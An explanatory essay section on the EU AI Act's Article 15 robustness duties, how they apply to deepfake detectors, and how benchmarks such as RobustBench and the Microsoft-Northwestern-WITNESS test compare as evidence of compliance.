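The EU legally requires some AI systems to resist adversarial examples. Under Article 15 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working life. Developers must state the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

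Most image classifiers and deepfake detectors fall outside this duty because the Act limits its high-risk category to certain uses. These include some systems for recruitment, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. The European Commission's 2021 draft listed deepfake detection by police. The final law dropped that entry but covers systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, so a detector sold for that purpose is probably high-risk. A detector that a social network uses to moderate posts probably falls outside the category.

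The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 15 sets no minimum score, but it requires the Commission to work with specialist organisations to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A system that follows a harmonised standard, a technical document that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. None of RobustBench, the Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark or NIST's projects is a harmonised standard.

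A high score on any of them would not be enough to show compliance. RobustBench measures how well a model labels small photographs after changes of limited size, while Article 15 applies to a whole system in its intended use. The Act also calls for measures to detect and respond to attacks. A company with a fragile classifier might comply by strictly limiting queries, having people check the results and correcting mistakes quickly. Another company might fail despite a very robust classifier because it has no plan for the attacks that still succeed.

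A benchmark could more easily supply evidence against a company. If a developer claims 95% accuracy in the instructions for a police detector and an independent test on similar evidence finds 70%, the developer has to explain the gap. A regulator could also use RobustBench's methods by asking a company to name its threat model, run an adaptive attack and report the lowest accuracy found, all on the company's own system and data.

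### Who chooses the threats and who sees the scores?

| Scheme | Who picks the threats | How often the data change | Who sees the results | What follows from a poor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK framework | Home Office and partners | No public schedule | Government and police | Probably a lost public contract |
| Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS | The three organisations, plus cases from journalists and activists | Every spring and autumn, as planned | Whoever runs the test | Nothing automatic |
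| Guardians of Forensic Evidence | NIST gives guidance; each laboratory builds its own test | Periodically, with retests after software updates | The laboratory, and a court if the case gets there | The laboratory may reject the tool, or a judge the evidence |
| GenAI: Deepfakes 2026 | NIST | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The law names types of attack; developers assess their own system | No set data | Buyers see the stated accuracy; regulators can demand more | None by itself, but a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

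The UK framework has the best access to the crimes it is meant to address, but outsiders can't check whether its test files resemble those crimes. The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS data is open, so anyone can inspect it, but they can also train on it.

An official body could avoid much of this conflict by keeping the files secret and publishing each product's false alarms and missed fakes for every type of threat. Forgers could already learn most of this by paying for a commercial detector and trying it. The figures would be very useful to buyers, especially if the body also tested products at the thresholds their makers recommend.

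Frequent changes to the test data would matter more if scores had consequences. A company that could lose police contracts or access to the EU market has a strong reason to fit its product to the official test, and a forger has an equally strong reason to use whatever the test leaves out. Even the Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark, with updates planned every six months, could leave a new generator untested for that long.
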